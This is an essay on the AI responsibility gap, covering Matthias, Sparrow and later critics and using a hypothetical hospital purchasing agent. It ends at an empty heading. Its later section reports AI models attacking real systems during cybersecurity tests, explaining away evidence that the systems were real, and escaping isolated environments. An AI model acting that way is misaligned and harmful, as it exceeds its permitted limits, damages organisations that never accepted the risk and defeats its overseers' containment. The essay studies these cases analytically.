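# The responsibility gap in autonomous AI, and whether enforced halts can close it

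## What is the responsibility gap?

A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, who applied it to machines that learn in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Later writers applied it to autonomous weapons and then to artificial intelligence in general. Writers now also use it for AI agents, which plan and take actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with little supervision. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the traditional concept defective and proposes two narrower ones in its place.

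Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to buy its drugs. The agent compares open orders with stock, and it can place, change or cancel orders without asking anyone. It also keeps notes on its past work. After a clerk corrected it for ordering the same surgical gloves twice, it noted that two open orders for one product usually mean a mistake. One night some weeks later, it finds two open orders for the same drug. One is a standing order that supplies a particular patient, and the other is a one-off order for general stock, due a week later. The agent mistakes the standing order for a duplicate and cancels it. The patient misses a dose and falls seriously ill.

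The provider is the company that built the agent and supplies it. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. Its manager chose the agent on its behalf and decided what the agent may do. The pharmacist on duty that night could have reinstated the order with a phone call but received no alert. The patient suffered the harm. Suppose also that the provider tested the agent with reasonable care, that the manager followed the provider's instructions, and that the pharmacist had no reason to look at that order. If any one of these assumptions is false, someone may be at fault in the ordinary way.

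*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar case involving a real agent, which deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The person who made the request is an obvious candidate for blame, so this is a less clear example of a responsibility gap than the hospital case. The paper argues that responsibility becomes harder to assign when agents trigger one another's actions and owners, users and designers all contribute to the result.

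### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person. The control condition requires that the person could have influenced what happened. On one standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, this means the person could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen.

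The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example of control without knowledge. John, who works in a fitness centre, presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John acted freely, so he had control, but he did not know what he was doing, and that seems to excuse him. If he had ignored a warning sign above the button or thrown away the booklet that explained it, most philosophers would blame him for his ignorance, and through it for the broken arm.

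In *Designing Responsibility*, Dennis Thompson (2017) argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish a job fast. The executive need not have foreseen the particular act or who would commit it.

Philosophers disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Some require a belief that an event of exactly the kind that occurred might follow, while others require only a belief that somebody might be harmed. The hospital manager never imagined a cancelled standing order, so on the strict view she is not responsible. On the looser view she had enough foresight, because she knew that a purchasing agent would sooner or later get an order wrong and that a wrong order in a hospital can hurt someone. Whether the hospital case is a responsibility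 gap depends heavily on which view is right.

Knowledge and control can also belong to different people. The pharmacist could have reversed the cancellation but did not know it had happened. The provider's engineers knew in a general way that such agents make errors, but they had no control over this order. This split is a problem for regulators too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites Fraser and Suzor's view that accountability makes sense only where one responsible entity has knowledge and control at the same time.

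### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and in that way it hands control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Somebody who burns the house down with one is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. His argument can be set out in five premises:

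1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it. Control here includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives to choose from.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has that control as long as the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.
3. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is working, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or steer what it does in a particular situation.
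4. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs that people can fully check cannot handle tasks like traffic control or automated diagnosis.

The first four premises imply that society must either stop using learning machines or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Matthias thinks the fifth premise rules out stopping. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this position "fatalism", the view that the gap is new and intractable. The label is a little harsh, because Matthias ends by asking for a way to address the gap in moral practice and legislation.

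He does not think harm without a culprit is new. In one of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm by remote control, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the loss. In the next, the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each crossing was, and uses both to choose a route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator can say that no human command sent it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the decisive data entered the machine's memory only on Mars. The provider in the hospital case could say much the same about the lesson of the gloves.

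The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Matthias supports with several features of learning systems. A programmer can read and correct the statements in a conventional program, but a neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical connection strengths, so people can find out what it has learned only by testing it. Some systems go on learning by trial and error after installation. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great financial cost. Errors like this are part of how the lift learns, so its designer has to permit them. The manufacturer may be able to show that, say, 97% of such lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, but for Matthias this does not rule out the particular error and so does not settle who is responsible for it. Critics reply that people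 often answer for risks they knowingly impose. Software agents act where their makers cannot see them, and their faults may come to light much later. Other machines work too fast for a human supervisor, or have information that the supervisor lacks.

Most of today's agents do not change their underlying model while they work. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) describes deployed agents as largely static, with fixed parameters, and treats an external memory of written lessons as the practical way for them to adapt. Such a memory can change an agent's behaviour considerably. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who work for a company that develops a memory system of this kind, tested it on simulated customer conversations at a bank (*Learning on the Job*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 completed about 25% of attempts without memory and about 40% when it could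 store lessons from corrections to its failed attempts, with no change to the model itself. Every agent connected to the same store can use those lessons, and no human edited them during the experiment.

Agents learn in operation, as Matthias expected, but they record much of what they learn in plain language. Farhat and colleagues note that people can inspect and edit an external memory. Somebody at the hospital could have read the rule about duplicate orders in the agent's notes, even if it was still hard to predict how the model would apply it. That weakens the claim that foresight was impossible in principle, but leaves the more modest claim that nobody can afford to read everything. Matthias makes this claim too when he says that supervision may be impossible for economic reasons.

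### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this hides much of the problem, because people can be responsible in several senses and a system may disrupt one without affecting another. They distinguish four gaps.

The culpability gap is the one Matthias had in mind. People are culpable when they deserve blame for a wrong they had no justification or excuse for, and the gap arises when everyone involved has a good excuse. In the hospital, the provider could not predict the cancellation, the manager had followed the instructions, and the pharmacist did not know. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if such excuses became routine, people who design and run the systems would have less reason to take care, and victims would find it harder to get compensation. People angry about an injury might also blame a scapegoat.

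The patient may want an explanation more than someone to blame. Suppose the patient asks the pharmacist why the drug never came, and the pharmacist can say only that the system cancelled the order. This is a moral accountability gap, in which people can no longer explain their actions and reasons to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because the software that helped produce it is opaque. The duty at stake is answerability, which means owing others an explanation and justification whether or not one deserves blame.

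If the hospital is public, the manager also has to explain herself to a forum, such as a health authority, that can question her, judge her conduct and impose consequences. A public accountability gap appears when she cannot explain herself because the choices that mattered lie inside a private company's software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems of some US states. A private hospital would not have this gap in the strict sense, since the duty applies to people in public roles.

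The active responsibility gap arises before anything goes wrong. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals, and people may fail to fulfill it because they do not recognize it or lack the skill or motivation. The provider's engineers might regard the safety of the drug supply as the customer's responsibility. The manager might consider only the savings. The pharmacist might have a screen that lists everything the agent does but no training in reading it.

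An active responsibility gap can prevent a culpability gap. If the manager should have asked what a wrong cancellation would do to a patient but didn't, then her ignorance resembles John's when he ignored the sign, and someone is to blame. The hospital case is a culpability gap only if everyone took the precautions their jobs required.

### The problem of many hands

Harm can occur without an individual culprit even when no machine is involved. In a teaching example from TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands*, a fire brigade buys outfits made of a promising new material that turns out to cause cancer on contact with washing powder. An employee who cleans the outfits dies. The actions of four people, including the director who hired the designer, together led to the death, yet none of the four seems responsible for it.

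In his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson described this pattern in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors later gave a stricter definition, quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. They define the problem as occurring when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual member responsible.

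Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use this older problem against Matthias. They argue that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, and that AI creates new versions of them. AI lengthens the chain of contributors, so that a single automated car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from thousands of other drivers and several public agencies. Its technical opacity also makes it harder for anyone in the chain to meet the knowledge condition. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that language models fit this pattern because no designer, provider, regulator or user controls the particular answer a model gives, and each can point to the system's complexity to play down their own share of responsibility.

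Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, goes further and argues that the AI gap reduces entirely to many hands and collective agency. This conclusion may be hasty. In a case of many hands, as van de Poel and his co-authors define it, the collective is responsible, so the patient can at least turn to the hospital or the provider as an organisation. But if Matthias's third premise holds, the manufacturer as a whole could not predict or control what the machine did, so it has the same excuse as its employees.

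Thompson argues in the 2017 paper that holding only the organisation responsible either treats all its members as equally to blame or excuses them all. He would instead appoint particular people in advance to oversee how the organisation works and to make or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, others will know whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster.

### Three proposed remedies

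Proposals for AI agents often share Thompson's aim of settling before the harm who will be in a position to act or explain.

An audit trail is a record of a system's actions, approvals and circumstances that an organisation keeps for later inspection. It is meant to restore answerability. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) want such a record to establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. At the hospital, it might show the cancellation, the stored lesson about duplicates and the lack of human approval. Supporters also hope that it will help assign blame. *AUDITA* (2026) presents its auditing system as a response to the culpability and public accountability gaps. The record can help the patient who missed a dose only if somebody reads it in time.

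An enforced halt is a stop that the surrounding software or hardware imposes on an AI. The AI cannot skip it, and it ends only when a set condition is met. It is meant to restore control, so it has to come before the consequence that matters. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a system may have such a checkpoint for deleting files but not for sending messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reserves its "hard gate", a mandatory wait for explicit approval, for irreversible or high-stakes actions such as sending money. For actions that look recoverable, the agent goes ahead and notifies the user, who can undo them. A designer could easily have classed canceling an order as recoverable.

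Human review is a person's decision to approve, change or refuse an action that the system proposes. It is meant to restore knowledge and control to the same person. With a halt and a review, the pharmacist would have seen both orders in time to keep the right one. Matthias had already dismissed this idea in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available. He wrote that if a human expert could check every such machine, nobody would need the machine. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that if an agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour, approving each action would destroy the gain that made it worth using. They would have people set the agent's limits beforehand, including the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. In the hospital, the patient's dose would then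 depend on whether somebody had thought to include cancelled orders among those conditions.

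## Do responsibility gaps really exist?

Three years after Matthias made his argument about learning machines in general, the philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons, and many who deny that there is a gap are replying to him. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-piloted aircraft bombing a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI identifies the target correctly and bombs it for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden or because the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

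Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, enemies deserve at least that much respect, and their relatives deserve to know who killed them and why. He allows that accidents in any war sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to weapons that would typically do so.

### Programmer, commander, machine

The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the people who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. A system that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

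The commander is harder to excuse. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target and is responsible if they do. Sparrow says the same of officers who use existing autonomous weapons. But he expects future weapons to choose their own targets, in a strong sense of "choose" that he admits is somewhat mysterious. The commander's orders would then influence what the weapon does without determining it, so punishing her for its decisions becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

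The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Holding someone responsible means treating them as a fit target for blame and punishment, and Sparrow argues that nothing counts as punishment unless it can make its target suffer. An army could destroy the aircraft, but that is hard to see as punishment. If engineers did build a machine whose suffering mattered to us as a person's does, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats the lack of an appropriate subject of punishment as a separate objection to such weapons. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) concludes that machines should not have freedom of action in the first place, because they cannot be blamed.

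Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier. A child makes real decisions, so the adults who give the orders do not fully control what happens, but the child understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects machines to stay in this middle position for the foreseeable future. An army could blame the commander anyway, but it would then be treating its own officers unfairly to meet a duty to the enemy. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

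Sparrow's argument depends on a stronger premise than Matthias's. Matthias thinks that operators have an excuse if they cannot predict or control what a machine does. Sparrow thinks that a commander is still responsible for an unpredictable weapon, as with artillery, and is excused only when the machine really makes its own decisions. In the hospital case, an agent that cancels a drug order because of a misleading note about gloves looks more like a shell that lands off target than a subordinate who disobeys. So even on Sparrow's account, the manager who put the agent to work may be responsible.

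He also considers requiring a person to approve every attack. He accepts that this would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat speeds up and enemies learn to jam the radio link. Even with a person in charge, part of the problem would remain. If a fighter pilot fires because a computer has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how much of the blame belongs to the pilot.

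### People who want someone to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that robots will create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. People who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and many legal and moral philosophers think they are right to. As robots take over more work, they will cause more of the harm, but they are unlikely to meet the conditions for deserving punishment. Danaher thinks this gap is harder to close than a gap in legal liability, because a law can make a manufacturer compensate victims without proof that anyone did wrong, but it cannot make an innocent person deserve punishment.

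There is some evidence that the anger is real. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. A critic can accept that victims want a culprit but deny that they ought to have one, in which case the remedy is to change people's expectations. But that takes time, and meanwhile people may direct their anger at whoever is nearest, which in the hospital would probably be the pharmacist. So a retribution gap can do damage even if Sparrow's gap doesn't exist.

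### Three different denials

Critics make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that no gap exists, because somebody is always responsible or because nobody ought to be. The second is that gaps exist but are nothing new. The third is that gaps exist but do little harm. A critic can hold more than one of these, but they need different evidence. A critic who shows that bridges and medicines also cause harm for which nobody is to blame has admitted that gaps exist, and has given little evidence of how much harm the gaps do.

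### The case that no gap exists

Johannes Himmelreich defends the view that the commander is responsible by examining what she controls. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if she could give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she did not. Suppose she sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular building. She did not control the bombing of that building, because in a slightly different situation the weapon would have picked another building or none, but she did control whether the weapon went out, and therefore whether people in the region faced the risk.

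Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough for responsibility. He imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Because the killer means to do harm and the commander may not, Himmelreich adds a second case, in which the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber. The climber and one of the rescuers die. The head of the team has to answer for taking the risk, and perhaps apologise, even if the decision was right.

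This is a good argument for answerability but a weaker one for blame, because Himmelreich leaves open when the commander is also blameworthy. In the hospital, the manager controlled whether an agent that sometimes makes mistakes could cancel orders on its own, so she owes the patient an explanation of why she allowed it. Owing an explanation does not show that she did anything wrong, and the culpability gap was about wrongdoing.

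*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, goes further, arguing that people who take such risks can deserve punishment. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car when it hits the cyclist, but knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive anyway. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car does not know when or where it will crash, but does know that cars can hit cyclists. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The dispute therefore shifts from control to knowledge, and to how specific foresight has to be.

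Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attack the comparison with child soldiers. They accept that children can create real gaps, as when two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in Britain in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible. But when the Lord's Resistance Army abducts children and arms them, its leader, Joseph Kony, is plainly responsible for the people they kill. Anyone who gives a weapon to someone not competent to use it is negligent and answers for the result. Simpson and Müller say the same about anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot.

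The negligence in this example depends on the children's incompetence. A robot might distinguish soldiers from civilians better than a human soldier, in which case sending the robot may not be negligent. Simpson and Müller acknowledge this, and under their own theory nobody is to blame for some deaths.

Others look for responsibility in the organisation around the machine. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command solves the problem. Nyholm (2017) questions the kind of independent agency that talk of gaps depends on, and compares cars and military robots to team members working under other people's supervision. These replies work best where supervisors already have clear duties, as in an army, where it is usually clear which officer answers for which unit. A hospital that rents an agent from a software company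 may have no comparable arrangement, and then the problem of many hands returns.

Another way to deny the gap is to say that nothing is missing when nobody is to blame. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer say a gap arises when it seems fitting to hold somebody to account to a certain degree, but there is no fitting candidate, or the candidates are less accountable than the case seems to demand. They think our everyday ideas of responsibility can handle new technology. In their view, anyone who took an unreasonable risk is to blame, and if nobody did, the harm was an accident for which it was never fitting to blame anyone.

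The usual answer is to compare the machine with the person it replaced. If a hospital clerk had cancelled the standing order without checking what it was for, the clerk would have been at fault. The agent did the same thing, and nobody was at fault. On this view, a gap exists when no human is responsible for what a machine did, but a human in its place would have been. That explains why a missed dose seems different from a flood. Himmelreich offers a similar definition but notes that it also covers harm done by animals, and few people think a wolf attack leaves a troubling gap. A defender could reply that wolves, unlike the agent, aren't given jobs that people would otherwise do.

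Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap because responsibility is a flexible practice with several parts. We ask one another for explanations, and we criticise and correct one another. Tigard thinks these practices can adapt to include machines. People can already change an agent's instructions after an error or restrict what it may do. But correcting a machine does only part of what blame does between people. The agent may protect the next patient by rewriting its note about duplicate orders, but it cannot owe an apology to the patient affected by its error.

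### The case that gaps are nothing new

Simpson and Müller use bridge engineering to explain why nobody is responsible for some harms. A bridge must meet a required degree of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. It might have to last 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to 50 °C, and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If a seven-ton truck brings it down, the driver is responsible. If it falls because the concrete had too much sand, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if people die when it falls after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, nobody is at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

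A single case usually cannot show whether a medicine meets its standard. Suppose the standard for the malaria drug mefloquine allows at most one patient in 1,000 to hallucinate. If one patient hallucinates, only figures for many patients can show whether the rate is too high. The company may owe that patient compensation because it knowingly sells a drug with this risk, but it is not to blame if the drug meets the standard and is valuable enough overall. Simpson and Müller therefore distinguish a responsibility gap, which they deny, from a blameworthiness gap, which they accept. A robot that killed one civilian for every 100 enemy soldiers might be permissible, and then nobody would be to blame for the civilian deaths.

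Simpson and Müller do not think a lower total number of deaths is enough to justify using robots in war. They borrow an example from James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 deaths are expected. A policy that halves everyone's risk leaves 20 expected deaths. Another policy leaves only 11, but it raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. That seems unfair to the million, because it makes them less safe for the sake of others. Simpson and Müller apply the same test to civilians on the enemy's side. Robots are permissible only if those civilians' risk of unjust death is lower than it would be with an all-human army, and as low as the technology allows.

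In the hospital, this would mean comparing the agent with the clerks it replaced. If patients on standing orders are safer with the agent, and the provider has made it as safe as it reasonably can, the missed dose is a permissible malfunction. The patient might have a claim to compensation, but nobody would be to blame. If the agent saves money by exposing those patients to more risk, the people who approved it are at fault.

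Even so, autonomy may make an old problem much larger. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, agree that delegating a task to anyone leaves some gap, because the other person may not do what we expect. They argue that autonomous systems widen this gap, for much the same reasons Matthias gave, and also make safety testing harder. Regulators can test one car or aircraft and expect others of the same design to behave the same way, but two learning systems of the same design can behave differently after learning from different data. It may then be hard to tell a design error from a learning error.

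This weakens the comparison with bridges. A tolerance level helps to assign blame only if somebody can state the conditions a product must withstand and measure whether it does. Agents' tasks are so varied that an agent may have a low average error rate and still err often in one unusual situation, such as two open orders for the same drug. The claim that gaps are old is right that harm without fault is not new, but it is less reassuring for agents, because the methods that keep such harm rare for bridges and medicines do not yet work as well for them.

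Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that there are responsibility gaps, arguing that harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. They think the real problem is that a machine may pose more risk than is morally acceptable, which they call a control gap. Their proposal usefully directs attention to something people can fix before anyone gets hurt. But it does little for the victim of a machine whose risk was acceptable, who still has nobody to blame, and it does not settle which risks are acceptable.

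### The case that gaps do little harm

Peter Königs argues that people who worry about responsibility gaps need to say more clearly when gaps occur and explain why they are bad. He considers two reasons for concern, that gaps have bad consequences and that they violate the rules of just war, and finds neither convincing. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that it is incoherent to call something a responsibility gap and deny that it matters, because the term already implies that it does. For him, a gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mostly an objection to Königs's choice of words. Königs could instead say that sometimes nobody is responsible and that this is tolerable, and the substantive question would be the same.

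*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* supports the same conclusion by examining what blame is for. One purpose is prevention, but a programmer can often correct a faulty system without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm that the victim's life had value, and a funeral can do that too. Neither fully replaces blame. A programmer who can repair the system still needs a reason to do so, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worried that routine excuses would weaken that reason. A funeral honours someone who died of an illness equally well, so it cannot show that anything wrong happened.

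Sparrow himself later based his case against autonomous weapons on respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that autonomous weapons are no different in this way from widely accepted ones. If so, people who find killing by robot disrespectful should also object to many weapons that armies already use.

In later work, Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option seriously wrongs someone, as when doctors have one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. People who make these decisions may suffer for years or face undeserved blame, and handing the choice to a machine can spare them that. Danaher does not think this is always right, since responsibility also has value. The benefit goes mainly to the person who would have had to decide. The family of the patient who did not get the bed may still want to know why, and somebody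 still had to make the earlier and possibly tragic choice of what the machine should take into account.

### A real case: Anthropic's test incidents

On July 30, 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the real computer systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. On September 9 it disclosed a fourth incident. In each test, a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. An outside company had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration gave the models access. They then attacked real systems while pursuing the task.

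Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew of it. It also says the companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet before the tests began, monitoring the tests as they ran, and reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. None of these precautions required anyone to predict what a particular model would do. A person who runs attack exercises can foresee that an open connection might lead to an attack on a real target.

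The dates make ignorance a weaker excuse. The first incident happened in January, though Anthropic disclosed it last, and the next was in April. By then there was already a transcript showing that a model had reached the internet during one of the partner's tests. Anthropic identified the January incident only in August, but would have found it sooner if it had read its own records more closely.

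It is harder to say who could have foreseen how the models behaved once they were online. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of that explanation after finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both behaviours in the documents it publishes about its models. But its checks before release had not shown how severe the problem was, and it had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

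On the looser view of foresight, Anthropic foresaw enough to be responsible, because it knew that its models sometimes acted recklessly and that a reckless model in an attack exercise could do damage if it got out. On the strict view, nobody foresaw conduct this severe, so nobody was responsible for that part of the harm. Sparrow's excuse for programmers who disclose a weapon's limits is little help here, because it passes responsibility from the maker to the user, and Anthropic was both. The organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to any risk.

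Blame is harder to assign for one training decision. Anthropic trained the model in the most serious incident without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of getting around a legitimate obstacle. It had weak evidence that these exercises made models lazy, and the version trained without them did only slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests, within the variation it had seen before. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake that came from imperfect information. If the decision was reasonable at the time, this could be, at least in part, a real example of harm that nobody deserves blame for. These accounts come from Anthropic, whose own conduct is in question, but it has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents separately.

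Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a practice of reviewing failures without assigning blame. It thereby accepted a duty to explain what happened and prevent a repetition, but it did not identify anyone at fault, and two companies contributed to the misunderstanding. This looks more like a problem of many hands than the gap Matthias described, because the organisations can answer for what happened. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. A gap may remain for the extra harm that came from the models' unexpected persistence.

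Two other incidents from the same summer lead to different answers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. The testers chose to connect the model, so Himmelreich's point about control over a risk applies directly. In the other incident, as Anthropic recounts, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. This is closer to a real gap, because the people who built the environment had no way of knowing about the flaw and so could not have repaired it. They could still have asked what would happen if the isolation failed. Anyone who runs such a test now has less of an excuse, since these disclosures have made that kind of failure foreseeable.

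## What would make a person responsible for what a machine does?

Suppose the hospital changes its purchasing agent so that it cannot cancel an order until the pharmacist on duty approves. The agent finds two open orders for the same drug, halts, and asks the pharmacist whether to cancel one as a duplicate. He presses "approve", as he has done for dozens of real duplicates that week, and the patient misses a dose. This time a person made a decision just before the harm, but philosophers disagree about what makes someone responsible for what a machine does, and so about whether he is responsible. On some accounts his approval matters very little, and the manager would be responsible even if the agent had not asked.

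### Meaningful human control

In the debate about autonomous weapons, many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that having a human present is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on, or who misjudges what the system can do, takes part in the process but does not meaningfully control it.

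Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of ordinary responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see a reason to go outside, such as someone needing help, but be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person responds to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two conditions.

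The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different. A system can give correct answers and still fail this test. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The hospital's agent made a similar mistake. It responded to the number of open orders for a product, not to whether anyone needed them both, but this made no visible difference with surgical gloves.

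The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and how it might affect the world. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A better purchasing agent, for example, might almost always recognise a standing order and leave it alone. The provider's engineers might know that it still fails when a supplier changes its product codes, but assume that patient safety is the hospital's job. The manager might agree that it is her job, but believe the agent never fails. This agent would arguably meet the tracking condition, which allows for a reasonable threshold of reliability. It would fail the tracing condition because no one both knows its limits and feels responsible for what it does.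 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and call the result a responsibility gap. The original agent would have met the tracing condition but still failed the tracking condition if the manager had understood how crudely it identified duplicates and accepted that she would answer for its mistakes.

On this theory, a halt before each action is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can control an outcome from a distance if they plan well and understand the system they deploy. They therefore disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they doubt that commanders can yet control weapons from a distance. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the laws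 of war in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. Another option is to change the surroundings so that hard cases do not arise, as when a city gives self-driving cars their own lanes. The hospital could similarly have kept standing orders in a system that the agent could not reach.

The pharmacist's click adds little by this standard. He does not know that the agent cannot tell a standing order from a duplicate, and the question on his screen gives him no reason to suspect it. If the screen had shown what each order was for, and he had had time to read it, then he and the agent together would have tracked the patient's need, and he could have been the person the tracing condition requires. The manager had an earlier duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot must check, or have others check, whether the cockpit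 systems will let the pilot do the job, and that designers must make such a check possible. The missed dose traces back to the manager if she never asked whether the agent would let her staff protect patients, and to the provider if it made that question impossible to answer.

The theory works better as a standard for design than as a way to find someone responsible afterwards. When nobody meets the tracing condition, the theory explains the responsibility gap but does not close it. Even a system that meets both conditions will sometimes cause harm, because a reliability threshold allows some errors. The person who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it may then have done nothing wrong.

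### Accepting responsibility in advance

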